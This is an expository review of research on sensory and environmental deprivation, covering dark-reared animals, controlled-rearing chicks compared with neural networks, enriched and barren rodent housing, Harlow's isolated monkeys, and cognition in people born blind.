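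In dark-reared cats and ferrets, many cells in the visual cortex come to prefer lines at a particular angle without any visual experience, but they gradually lose this selectivity if the darkness continues. Wiesel likewise concluded from his own experiments that innate mechanisms provide highly specific connections, which then need early visual experience to survive and develop fully. The maintenance claim is therefore true of the visual cortex, and Caledonian2 could fairly cite this evidence, though it falls far short of showing that a deprived mind would go mad and die.

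The effect of darkness on the alternating bands also differs between species. The bands form in monkeys raised in the dark, but kittens appear to need vision for them to develop normally. *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species* reports that in rats, darkness stops the bands from maturing after the third week.

### Riesen's chimpanzees

In the 1940s the psychologist Austin Riesen raised two chimpanzees in almost total darkness until they were 16 months old. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed a moving lamp. But they did not blink when something came towards their faces, and they did not recognise their feeding bottle until it touched them. Their retinas later turned out to be damaged, which may partly explain these failures.

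Riesen tried to separate the effects of light from those of pattern with two more chimpanzees. Debi got an hour and a half of light each day through a translucent mask, which kept her retinas healthy but let no shapes through. Kora had ordinary sight for the same amount of time. At seven months Debi saw about as badly as the dark-reared pair had, while Kora saw far better. However, the comparison rests on one chimpanzee in each condition. *Recovery from Early Blindness* also questions whether studies like Riesen's can support conclusions about normal development, since they reveal arrested development and its consequences.

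Deprived animals may still want to see. Wendt, Lindsley and colleagues (1963), in *Self-maintained visual stimulation in monkeys after long-term visual deprivation*, raised newborn monkeys in darkness for 16 months, except for an hour a day of unpatterned light. They then gave the monkeys a lever that turned on the same light. The monkeys pressed it far more often than normally raised monkeys did, and apparently never tired of it.

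### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

An animal can see plenty of patterned light without its own actions changing what it sees. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them, two at a time, into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked. The other sat in a small box, which a system of bars moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both kittens saw much the same scene pass by, but only the walking kitten controlled the movement.

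Held and Hein then tested the kittens on the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. *How we know what babies know* credits the psychologist Eleanor Gibson with devising this apparatus. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side. Those that had ridden chose the deep side about as readily as the shallow one. They also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, or to blink at an approaching object. They could see well enough to follow a moving object with their eyes, but they couldn't use sight to guide their bodies.

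Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight. But they tested only ten pairs of kittens, and the kittens that had been carried instead of walking behaved normally after two days of running around in a lighted room, so they could quickly learn whatever they had missed.

In 1970, Hein and his colleagues tested whether the riders had learned to see depth but had become too passive to react to it. They let each kitten walk with one eye uncovered and ride with the other. Each kitten then passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the eye it had used while riding. A kitten that had only become passive would have failed with both.

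Richard Walk and colleagues raised a more serious problem in 1988. They suspected that the riders had been bored, so they let some kittens that were kept from walking watch toy cars race around a track. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Other researchers had also struggled to repeat the original result. Walking therefore seems to help kittens learn about depth, perhaps by making them pay attention, but it probably isn't necessary. Since a kitten in a box can still turn its head and eyes, none of these experiments shows what happens to an animal that has never controlled any of its sensory input.

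### Chicks raised with a single object

Kittens need their mothers, which makes it hard to control everything they see. Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and need no parental care, so an experimenter can control what they see from the start. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, uses chambers in which two of the walls are display screens. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) describes an experiment in which the team moved each chick from a dark incubator to one of these chambers. For the chick's first week, the screens showed only one virtual object, from a limited range of angles.

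Chicks imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life and then try to stay near it. Wood could therefore show the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other, and record where the chick spent its time. Most chicks recognised their object from angles they had never seen. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists further abilities in chicks raised with one object, including separating an object from its background and keeping track of it when it is hidden. The paper calls this "one-shot" learning, which is slightly misleading because a chick that spends a week with one object looks at it an enormous number of times.

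How the object moves is crucial. Wood and his colleague Samantha Wood found that chicks raised with a slowly rotating object recognised it from new angles, while chicks raised with a fast-rotating one recognised it only from angles close to those they had seen. Chicks also failed if the object's views did not follow smoothly from one another. A likely reason is that the brain treats images that arrive close together as views of the same thing. This works if the object turns slowly, because each view resembles the last. The chicks that failed had plenty of visual data, but the views changed too abruptly for this to work.

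### Giving a network the same views

Machine-learning systems usually need thousands to millions of labelled pictures to recognise objects, so chicks seem to learn far more efficiently. Wood's team suspected the comparison was unfair, since a moving chick also takes in a great many images. To give an artificial network the same experience, they built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a virtual chick would see as it moved around. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), they collected 80,000 of these images for each of four rearing conditions.

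The networks learned without labels. In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Wood writes that they developed the same object recognition skills as chicks by reducing their errors in predicting what comes next. He describes them as having no innate knowledge. If he is right, a chick needs very little built-in knowledge of objects to learn to recognise them, and one object in an empty room supplies enough data.

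But the match is looser than that summary suggests. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports that its networks went through their training images 500 times, whereas a chick lives through its first week once. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes a more demanding comparison, in which the machines also had to develop a preference for the object by themselves, as an imprinting chick does. Only some of them imprinted, and they differed significantly from the chicks at recognising the object. Networks with identical designs, raised in the same simple surroundings, also behaved very differently from one another, while most of the chicks developed the same ability. The simplest explanation is that chicks hatch with something those networks lacked, which steers them towards this ability.

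### What chicks can do almost from the start

The neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues have spent years looking for abilities that chicks have with hardly any experience. In 2009 they reported on three- or four-day-old chicks that had grown up with a small set of identical objects. While a chick watched, the experimenters hid three of the objects behind one screen and two behind another, and the chick tended to go to the three. In a harder version, they then moved some of the objects from one screen to the other, one at a time. The chicks still tended to choose the screen with more objects behind it, so they had apparently kept track of additions and subtractions they could not fully see.

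Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara later hid the object a chick had imprinted on and gave the chick a choice of two screens, only one of which was tall enough, wide enough or slanted enough to conceal the object. Chicks consistently went to the screen that could be hiding it. But they had practised finding the object behind screens before the test, so they might have learned then that hidden objects continue to exist.

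Wood's own laboratory has since produced better evidence against that explanation. The team raised chicks in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another, and the chicks still succeeded on tests of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. In another virtual world, objects jumped to a different place whenever they were out of sight. The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw a hidden object stay in place, yet they behaved as though hidden objects stay put. They could not have learned this from what they had seen since hatching, which contradicted it.

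In 1688, the philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, would recognise them on first gaining sight (Medical Xpress, 2024). Locke thought that people have to learn how touch and sight correspond. To test this idea in chicks, Elisabetta Versace and her colleagues kept newly hatched chicks in the dark with either smooth or bumpy objects. When they turned on the light, chicks that had touched smooth objects approached smooth ones more than the other chicks did. Chicks, at least, appear not to need to learn the correspondence, though telling smooth from bumpy is easier than telling a cube from a sphere.

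### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Faces matter so much to monkeys that they might have evolved to recognise them without practice. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported on infant macaques raised for six months to two years by keepers who hid their own faces. The monkeys had toys and other things to look at. When they first saw photographs of faces, they preferred them to pictures of objects and could tell individuals apart, whether human or monkey. Sugita then let them see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. After that they were good at telling apart individuals of the species they had seen, but had difficulty with the other.

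In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues published what looks like the opposite result. They also raised macaques without letting them see faces, then scanned their brains. Monkeys normally develop patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. The deprived monkeys had no such patches, but they did have patches that responded to hands, and their brains had a normal basic map of the visual field. They did not look at faces more than at other things, but they did look more at hands, which they had seen all their lives as people fed and handled them.

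Part of this conflict arises because the two teams measured different things. Sugita tested whether monkeys could tell faces apart, which a monkey might do using its general ability to recognise shapes, without a specialised patch. Arcaro and colleagues tested whether the patch existed. Both findings could be correct if the general ability is present early and experience builds the specialised patch on top of it.

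The disagreement about where the monkeys looked is harder to resolve. Sugita's tests paired photographs of faces with photographs of objects, while Arcaro's monkeys could look at hands, which they had good reason to find interesting. A weak inborn preference for faces might show up only when the alternative is dull. The preference might also fade if nothing reinforces it, as the selectivity of cells does in dark-reared cats, but Sugita's monkeys kept theirs for up to two years. Both studies used few animals, and differences in how the keepers raised them could matter too. Settling the disagreement would require giving both groups the same tests.

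### Flexible brains and structured bodies

Wood and his colleagues have developed a general theory from the chick and network experiments. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* argues that intelligence develops when a flexible, general-purpose brain adapts to the experiences that a specialised body produces. Samantha Wood (2026) presented the same view in a conference talk. On this account, the retina, cochlea, skin and muscles filter the world into orderly patterns that the brain learns from. Before birth, the body generates activity that gives the cortex its first organisation. Later, it produces the stream of views from which the animal learns about objects. The theory holds that the brain does not require built-in knowledge of objects, because an eye on a walking animal supplies the smooth sequences that the chicks needed.

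The theory explains object recognition well. A nativist, who holds that core mental skills are innate, can reply that it explains object permanence less well, since chicks had it without any relevant visual experience and kept it after thousands of contrary examples. A brain that only adapted to its input should have learned that hidden objects jump. Wood's side can answer that the chicks learned object permanence before hatching, from activity inside the egg. But it is unclear how such activity could teach a chick that objects persist, and the theory needs to explain this.

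The nativist can also point out that genes build the body. If the retina is structured so that a brain will inevitably learn about objects from it, then evolution has stored knowledge in the eye instead of the cortex, and the animal inherits it either way. Similarly, the "blank slate" networks that learn by predicting the next moment have a built-in assumption that the world changes in predictable ways, which is a useful prior in a room with a slowly turning object. These points don't refute the theory, but they make it much weaker evidence for empiricism than it first appears. Both sides agree that a newborn inherits a great deal, and they disagree mostly about where it is stored and how specific it is.

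The chicks are the most informative of these animals for the developmental claim. They learned to recognise an object from new angles even though their visual world had almost no variety. But they still saw plenty of structured images, which changed whenever they moved. The experiment shows that an animal can learn without variety in what it sees, at least for this skill, but it provides little evidence about whether an animal can learn without data.

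It is also a perceptual skill, like nearly all the others in these experiments. The blind-reared rats showed that an animal can do badly on visual tasks and still learn well through its other senses. The counting by Vallortigara's chicks comes closer to reasoning, but keeping track of a few companions may be a specialised skill that evolved in birds that live in groups.

Poor sight can also change an animal in ways a careless tester might mistake for low intelligence. Wiesel and Hubel describe a large, husky cat that had been the leader of about a dozen animals for its first three months. Once it had to rely on its deprived eye, it lost its position and became meek and cowardly. It was still subdued and anxious 18 months later. A cat in that state would probably do badly on almost any test. Experimenters who want to know how deprivation affects learning and problem-solving therefore have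 to leave the animal's senses intact and make its surroundings dull.

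## Barren surroundings and the ability to learn in animals

A rat in an ordinary laboratory cage can see, hear and smell, but very little happens to it. In the 1940s the psychologist Donald Hebb took some rats home as pets for his children and let them explore the house for several weeks. Back in the laboratory, they solved problems better than rats that had never left, and they kept or increased their lead over a series of tests. As *Psychobiology of plasticity* recounts, Hebb concluded that a richer early life had made them better able to benefit from new experience as adults, which he considered a mark of an intelligent person.

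### A maze with movable walls

Hebb and his colleague Kenneth Williams designed a maze that can be rearranged into many small problems, so that a rat can't do well just by memorising one route. Macmillan's *Hebb–Williams Maze* describes a version in which the rat has to get from a start box to food in a goal box, and investigators move the walls to make each new problem. A common form is a square about 76 centimetres across with 12 standard layouts. The experimenter counts the rat's errors, which are mostly trips into blind alleys. A low score means that the rat works out new routes quickly, though the test uses only maze problems.

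A house gives a rat space, objects, company, exercise and changing views all at once. In 1952 Bernard Hymovitch, who worked with Hebb, tried to find out which of these mattered. He kept some rats in a large enclosure full of objects, and others in small mesh cages that he moved around to change their view, in narrow "stovepipe" cages, or in enclosed running wheels. The rats from the mesh cages did about as well on the Hebb-Williams maze as those from the large enclosure, while the rats from the stovepipes and wheels did worse. Varied things to look at apparently mattered more than room to run. Rats also gained more from the large enclosure if they lived there when young.

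### The Berkeley cages

The best-known experiments on enrichment began almost by accident. Mark Rosenzweig, Edward Bennett and their colleagues at Berkeley wanted to know whether brain chemistry could explain why some rats solve problems better than others. They measured an enzyme that breaks down the neurotransmitter acetylcholine and found that its activity in the cortex correlated with the rats' ability. But activity was also higher in rats that had trained on harder problems, and lowest in rats with no training, so training seemed to be changing the brain. Because training rats is slow and expensive, the team decided to vary their housing instead.

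The researchers randomly assigned littermates of the same sex to three kinds of housing. In the enriched condition, 10 to 12 rats shared a large cage with various objects, which the researchers changed every day. The standard colony was an ordinary cage with three rats, food and water. In the impoverished condition, each rat lived alone in an ordinary-sized cage.

*Enriching the Housing of the Laboratory Rodent* reports that parts of the cortex grew heavier and thicker in enriched rats than in impoverished ones. The differences in weight were small but extremely reliable, and were usually largest in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, which handles vision. Researchers also found about 10 per cent more spines on each stretch of certain dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, and at least 25 per cent more dendritic branching. Sight can't have been the only cause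 of the extra weight, because *Effects of Complex Environment and Blindness on Rat Brain* (Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett, 1962) found that a complex environment increased the weight of the cortex in both blinded and sighted rats.

A heavier cortex doesn't make an animal cleverer, so the learning results matter more here. Enriched rats did better on many tests, though not all, and their advantage was most likely to appear on complex tasks. But Rosenzweig and Bennett could not reproduce Hebb's finding that the advantage lasts. On three tests, including the Hebb-Williams maze, the isolated rats tended to catch up as testing went on. Even after 300 days of isolation, a long time for an animal that lives two or three years, a few weeks of training and testing in the mazes made up the loss in cortical weight.

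The brain changes were also not limited to early life. Rats that entered the different cages at 285 days old showed similar changes, although the effects were often larger in younger animals. Two hours a day in the enriched cage had about the same effect as living there all the time. *Psychobiology of plasticity* describes something similar in birds that hide food and retrieve it later. Their hippocampus grows larger than that of related species only if they get the chance to store food, but birds that first did so at nearly four months old still showed the growth.

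These results fit what Greenough and colleagues called experience-dependent development, in which the brain stores what happens to a particular animal. An isolated rat has less to store, but it still learns once something happens to it. Caledonian2's argument holds only if the rat has lost the ability to learn.

### Bright rats and dull rats

The effect of a barren cage can depend on the animal's genes. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, of rats, used two strains that breeders had selected for doing well or badly in mazes. They called the strains "bright" and "dull", but those words describe only how the rats did in mazes. Young rats of both strains grew up either in a rich cage, with ramps, tunnels, swings and other objects, or in a bare one with little except food and water. The researchers then tested them on the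 Hebb-Williams maze and compared them with rats from ordinary cages. The average numbers of errors were:

| Strain | Rich cage | Ordinary cage | Bare cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 111.2 | 117.0 | 169.7 |
| Dull | 119.7 | 164.0 | 169.5 |

In ordinary cages, the dull rats made 47 more errors than the bright ones. The gap shrank to 8.5 errors in rich cages and disappeared in bare ones. Compared with ordinary cages, rich cages reduced errors by about 44 in the dull rats but only 6 in the bright rats. Bare cages increased errors by 53 in the bright rats and by less than 6 in the dull rats.

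How much genes affect a rat's ability in mazes depends on its surroundings. When the two strains are raised in ordinary cages, they differ greatly, and since their housing is the same, we would attribute the difference to breeding. But the same strains don't differ at all when raised in bare cages, so we would conclude that breeding made no difference. Both conclusions are right for the cages in question. Geneticists call this an interaction, and it means that no single percentage can describe the effect of the genes.

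But the limits of the test could produce a similar pattern. If about 110 errors is the best any rat can do on these mazes, the bright rats had almost no room to improve, and the rich cage might have helped them in ways the score couldn't reflect. Likewise, the dull rats may already have been near the worst score the mazes allow. Harder and easier sets of mazes would help settle this.

The "ordinary" cages were also fairly barren, since the rats in them had company but no objects. Bright rats raised in ordinary cages did nearly as well as those raised with all the equipment. Rats of either strain from the bare cages did about as well as dull rats from ordinary cages. Those rats were poor at mazes, but that doesn't mean they had failed to develop a mind.

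### Restricted dogs and a chimpanzee in cardboard tubes

In a more severe experiment, William Thompson and Woodburn Heron raised puppies in partial social isolation from four weeks of age until they were seven to ten months old. Fox and Stelzner (1966), in *Behavioural effects of differential early experience in the dog*, report that these dogs later did worse than others even on a simple maze problem. The dogs were also hyperactive in new situations, exploring a great deal, and reacted diffusely to unfamiliar things.

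An animal that runs about excitedly will enter more blind alleys, so some of those errors may have come from excitement rather than poor reasoning. One way to tell is to keep testing, because a dog that is merely excited or unused to the apparatus should improve as the situation becomes familiar, while a dog that can't learn should not.

Fuller (1966), in *Transitory effects of experiential deprivation upon reversal learning in dogs*, tested beagles raised in isolation on reversal learning. In this task, a dog learns which of two places is correct, and the experimenter then switches them repeatedly, so that the dog has to change its response each time. The isolated beagles started out impaired, but the impairment shrank greatly over successive reversals, and most of them eventually switched after one or two errors. This is nearly perfect, because a dog can't know about a switch until it has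 made an error. Fuller concluded that restricted rearing had not permanently damaged their ability to solve problems.

In a 1951 study, Henry Nissen, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes raised a chimpanzee called Rob with his forearms and lower legs encased in cardboard cylinders from the age of about four weeks until he was two and a half. He could see normally and move around somewhat, but he could not handle objects or explore his own body with his fingers.

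Rob later learned to tell things apart by sight about as well as other chimpanzees, but he did poorly on tasks that relied on touch. In one task he had to turn his head towards whichever hand the experimenter touched. A normal chimpanzee learned this in some 200 trials, but Rob was still making errors after about 2,000. He also had trouble reaching accurately for a spot on his own body. Like the rats that grew up without vision, he had a specific deficit. Rob was only one animal, but his success on visual tasks is evidence that a chimpanzee can learn normally by sight without first handling the things it sees.

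### Learning to learn

Most of these tests measure how quickly an animal solves a problem. The psychologist Harry Harlow found a way to measure whether it gets better at solving problems in general, or at least problems of one type. The National Academies' *Harry Frederick Harlow* traces the idea to his year at Columbia University in 1939–40. There he attended a seminar by the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who studied abstract thinking by having people sort blocks of various sizes, colours and shapes.

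In Harlow's procedure, a monkey sees two unfamiliar objects, such as a funnel and a toy car. One covers a piece of food and the other covers an empty well. The monkey may lift only one. The experimenter then presents the same two objects again, sometimes swapping their positions but always keeping the food under the same object. After several trials, the experimenter introduces a new pair, and the monkey has to learn again which object covers the food.

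Nothing about the two objects indicates where the food is, so on the first trial of any problem a monkey can only guess, and will be right half the time. On the second trial, a monkey that understands the game can be right every time by choosing the same object again if it found food and switching if it didn't.

Medin (1972) reports the results of Harlow's monkeys on 344 such problems. They chose correctly on 52 per cent of second trials in the first eight problems, hardly better than guessing, and on more than 90 per cent in the last 112. As a rough guide, suppose a monkey applies the rule on some fraction *p* of problems and guesses on the rest, so that its score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. A score of 52 per cent gives *p* = 4 per cent, and a score of 90 per cent gives *p* = 80 per cent.

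The objects keep changing, so the monkey must have learned something that isn't specific to any of them. Harlow called this a learning set. Schrier (1984), in *Learning how to learn*, defines the process as learning such problems progressively faster through training on a series of them. This ability is closer to general intelligence than anything a single maze can measure, but it is still narrow because the hundreds of problems all have the same solution.

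### Monkeys that grew up alone

Harlow's laboratory at Wisconsin also raised rhesus monkeys in isolation, which allowed it to give them the same tests. Monkeys in total isolation saw no other monkeys. Those in partial isolation lived alone in wire cages, where they could see and hear others but not touch them.

Isolated monkeys rocked back and forth, feared unfamiliar objects and reacted unpredictably to slight changes in their surroundings. Males that grew up without companions were generally unable to mate, and females made poor mothers. Fox and Stelzner also list poorer learning among the effects that earlier researchers reported.

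The later learning tests gave a more favourable picture. In 1969 Harlow, Kenneth Schiltz and Margaret Harlow reported that isolated monkeys could form learning sets about as well as other monkeys, once the experimenters had taken enough time to get them used to the apparatus. Gluck, Harlow and Schiltz (1973), in *Differential effect of early enrichment and deprivation on learning in the rhesus*, monkey, then compared partially isolated monkeys with monkeys from enriched surroundings on three kinds of task:

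- In two-choice discrimination, the monkey learned which of two objects covered food. The two groups did equally well.
- In delayed response, the monkey watched the experimenter hide food, then had to wait before choosing a place to look. Again the groups did not differ.
- In the oddity tasks, the monkey saw several objects and had to choose the one that differed from the rest. The enriched monkeys did better on the complex versions.

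Oddity problems are harder because the monkey has to respond to a relation among the objects. If it sees two cups and a ball, the ball is correct, but if it sees two balls and a cup, the cup is correct. The isolated monkeys' deficit on these problems may therefore be a real loss of something close to abstract reasoning, which fits the finding that enrichment helps rats most on complex tasks. The deficit also means that normal scores on easy tasks are not enough to show that isolation leaves intelligence intact.

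Richard Davenport, Charles Rogers and Duane Rumbaugh reported in 1973 on chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in very restricted conditions. Even after many years in much better conditions, they did worse than wild-born chimpanzees at transferring what they had learned when the rewarded object changed. The wild-born animals had different mothers and had begun life in a forest, so we can't tell which missing experience was responsible. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with those from rats and beagles, which caught up. Apes may depend more on early experience than dogs do, or the chimpanzees may have needed more practice than the test gave them.

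Even these chimpanzees learned, and the isolated monkeys' deficits were mostly social. Harlow and Stephen Suomi took monkeys that had spent six months in isolation and housed them with younger, normally raised monkeys, which clung to them and tried to play. Over the following months the isolated monkeys recovered much of their social behaviour.

### Fear, exercise and the ordinary cage

Fear may explain much of what looks like low ability. Gluck and colleagues found that enriched monkeys tested where they lived did better than monkeys taken to an adjoining room for testing. If moving next door can lower a monkey's score, a frightening apparatus might lower it a great deal. In 2009, Anjanette Harris, Rick D'Eath and Susan Healy found a similar effect in rats. Enriched rats did better at a spatial task because they spent less time hugging the walls, a sign of anxiety in rats.

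In a chapter of *Environmental Influences*, edited by Glass (1968), the psychologist William Mason suggests that excessive emotional arousal is also part of the reason deprived monkeys mate badly and neglect their young. The only socially deprived females reported to have cared adequately for their first infants were unusually "tractable". Mason traces the excessive arousal mainly to a lack of varied sensory input early in life. On his account, a dull upbringing can leave an animal too agitated to use an ability it still has.

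Fear doesn't easily explain why the isolated monkeys failed only at complex oddity, since a frightened monkey should do badly at everything. But anxiety might disrupt difficult tasks more than easy ones. To test whether fear caused the failures, experimenters would have to calm the monkeys first, measure their fear as well as their errors, and see whether the deficit remains.

Exercise is another complication, because animals in large cages with toys also move around more. In 2012 Martina Mustroph and colleagues gave some mice toys, some a running wheel and some both. The mice with wheels grew more new neurons in the hippocampus and did better at finding a hidden platform in a pool of water. Toys without a wheel had neither effect. These results may not conflict with Hymovitch's, whose rats had wheels but did badly on mazes, because those rats were shut inside their wheels with almost nothing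 to see and took a different test. The mice with wheels may also have done better in the pool because they were fitter and swam better. Still, without controlling for exercise, researchers can't attribute all the benefit of an enriched cage to what the animals learned there.

Rosenzweig, Bennett and colleagues concluded that living in a group could not by itself account for the effects of enrichment on the brain. They kept groups of 12 rats for 30 days in several environments, including a large cage with varied objects and the same kind of cage without them.

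All of these comparisons also depend on what counts as normal, because a difference between rich and poor cages could mean that the rich cage adds something or that the poor one takes something away. Diamond, Rosenzweig and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Effects of environmental enrichment and impoverishment on rat cerebral cortex* (1972) by comparing both groups with rats from the standard colony. The effects of enrichment were more prominent in the upper part of the cortex, so the difference did not come only from isolated rats falling behind. But the standard colony rats lived three to a plain cage, which is hardly a normal life for a rat. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Jessica Cait and colleagues found that conventional laboratory housing makes rodents sicker and shortens their lives compared with better-equipped housing, so the "enriched" cage is probably best understood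 as a less deprived one.

That makes the experiments more relevant to the developmental claim, since even the control animals had grown up with little variety. But none of the animals lacked sensory data. A rat alone in a cage still smells its food, feels the floor and hears the building, and what it senses changes whenever it moves. These animals lacked variety and company, but most of them learned well enough once they had settled in.

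The results may not fully apply to people either. Mason argues that human behaviour depends more on support from the surroundings than any other primate's does, but less on any specific kind of experience. If he is right, a human infant who lacks one kind of experience should be less likely than an infant monkey to stop developing, because another kind can take its place.

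## People born blind, deafblind or unable to move

Mason suggests that a human infant can replace one kind of experience with another. This is easiest to check in people who have lacked a sense, or the use of their limbs, since birth. Diseases, injuries and mutations cause these conditions, rather than experiments, and they often have other effects too.

### Blind infants and blind adults

In 1968 the psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg described ten blind infants who sat and stood at close to the usual ages but were late to reach, crawl and walk. Sighted babies typically reach towards a toy that makes a noise at five or six months, and blind babies often at twelve months, according to the American Action Fund for Blind Children and Adults. Walking is late for a related reason. A blind child does not set off across a room until the age at which he reaches for sounds, according to the State of Connecticut's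 *Impact Of Visual Impairment On Development*.

Fraiberg's explanation was that a baby doesn't know from a noise alone that there is something to grasp. A sighted baby sees a rattle while hearing it, so it quickly learns that the sound and the object go together. A blind baby has to discover this by touch, and until then it usually doesn't search for a toy it has dropped, even if the toy is still making a noise.

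Once blind children start moving around, they can learn a good deal about space. In *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child*, Landau, Spelke and Gleitman (1984) led a two-year-old girl, blind from birth, along certain paths between objects in an unfamiliar arrangement. She could then find her way along routes she had never taken, both between objects and between empty places. Her paths were not perfectly straight, which the researchers attributed to imprecise walking rather than faulty reasoning. Although she was only one child, her success suggests that a child can understand space without sight.

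Examiners usually give blind adults only the verbal half of a standard IQ test. Blind people with no other disability score about as well on it as sighted people, and they often do better at repeating strings of digits. In 2007 Noa Raz, Ehud Zohary and colleagues read lists of words to adults blind from birth and to sighted adults. The blind group remembered more of the words and were especially good at remembering their order. People who can't look around for a lost object have more reason to practise remembering sequences.

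Understanding number does not seem to depend on sight either. Shipra Kanjlia, Lisa Feigenson and Marina Bedny reported in 2018 that adults born blind compared the numbers of tones in two sequences as precisely as sighted adults did. Blind people have also had careers in mathematics. Nicholas Saunderson, who held Newton's old chair at Cambridge from 1711, is the famous example, but he could see until smallpox blinded him at about the age of one. Abraham Nemeth is better evidence because he was blind from birth. He taught university mathematics for some thirty years and devised a braille code for it.

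Many blind children also have other conditions. *A Systematic Review of the Literature on Parenting of Young Children with Visual Impairments* (van den Broek, van Eijden and colleagues, 2016) cites a Nordic study in which almost two thirds of children with severe visual impairment had additional impairments. Extremely premature birth, for instance, can damage both the eyes and the brain. A low average score across all blind children would therefore be very weak evidence of what sight contributes.

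Researchers usually deal with this by studying only blind children with no other diagnosis, but that can bias the sample the other way. If a child develops badly, doctors may look for another diagnosis and find one, which excludes the child from the sample. In 2002, Naomi Dale and Patricia Sonksen reported on 69 young children with severe visual impairment and no known additional impairment. Some of those with the least sight stalled or lost skills in their second or third year. Nobody knows how many of these children had brain conditions that doctors had missed. Others may have had too little to interest them, since it takes more effort to entertain a baby who can't see what you are holding.

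Some of the delays also come from the tests. Earlier experimenters had found that blind children were at least four years late in understanding that another person can hold a false belief. Michael Brambring and Doreen Asbrock suspected that the usual tasks required visual experience, so they designed versions that used touch and hearing and gave them to 45 blind children. The delay shrank to about a year and a half. In *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (2015), Sak-Wernicka found that blind adults could reason about other people's beliefs as well as sighted adults. But they differed in recognising what people in a conversation were thinking or feeling, probably because they could not see faces and gestures.

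### What blind people know about colour

John Locke argued that a person born blind could never understand words for colours. *Aligning sensations* quotes his story of a studious blind man who boasted that he now knew what scarlet meant, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. In the 1930s the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth called blind people's use of visual words "verbalism", because he thought the words were meaningless to them.

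Young blind children use visual words such as "look", and some clearly mean something by them. Landau and Gleitman, in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child*, followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years. After a mild initial delay, the children's speech developed normally. Landau and Gleitman then tested whether a blind three-year-old distinguished looking from touching. When they told her to touch a table, she tapped or banged it. When they told her to look at it, she ran her hands all over it. When they said "Touch the table but don't look at it", she banged it, then explored its surfaces once they said she could look.

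Blindfolded sighted children of the same age turned their covered eyes towards the table when told to look. So all the children seemed to take "look" to mean "explore with the sense you rely on most".

The blind girl also knew that her mother's way of looking was different from her own. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she held it up at a distance. When asked to show her mother the back of her trousers, she turned round. To stop her mother seeing an object, she blocked it with her body.

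To find out how she had learned this, Landau and Gleitman studied 15 hours of video of the mother and child. As they had expected, the mother said "look" and "see" mainly when an object was within the girl's reach. But she used nearly all her common verbs that way, so the girl could not have told them apart from this alone. The grammar was more helpful. People say "let's see if Granny's home" but not "let's put if Granny's home", and "give a book to someone" but not "see a book to someone". These patterns, together with what was near the girl's hands, were enough to distinguish every common verb from the others, though that doesn't prove she used them.

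Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, studied how much blind adults know about the visual world and whether they simply memorise what sighted people tell them. They gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by the animals' shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

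If blind people mostly memorise descriptions, they should agree best with sighted people about whatever is easiest to describe. To measure ease of description, the researchers asked the sighted people to label their piles and calculated how often two labels for the same animal would match. This index is the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all the different words used for an animal, divided by *N*(*N* − 1), where *n* is the number of times people used a particular word and *N* is the total number of words they used for that animal. It is 1 if everybody uses the same word and 0 if no two people do.

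| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted sorting | Agreement in sighted people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed least with sighted people about the animals' colour, even though colour was the easiest property to put into words. If they had relied on memorised descriptions, they would have agreed most about colour. The sighted group sorted the animals into clear white, pink, black and grey piles, but the blind group did not.

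Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it has a red breast. The blind participants' answers support this. About half of them thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted people chose the parrot. Fifty-five per cent of the blind group correctly said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Most sighted people said skin, probably because a shark's scales are too fine to see easily.

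Locke thought that a blind person can learn a statue's shape from a description because touch has already taught him what shapes are, but can't learn what white is that way because the word connects to nothing he has felt. Kim and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule out this explanation.

Another objection is that ordinary language is a poor guide to the colours of animals. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colours* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) argued this from an analysis of a large collection of film and television subtitles. Sighted people rarely have a reason to say that elephants are grey. If that is right, blind people may be good at learning from descriptions but hear very few that mention animals' colours. The inference from kinds would still explain their mistakes about hippos, but the low score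 for colour would be weaker evidence against memorisation.

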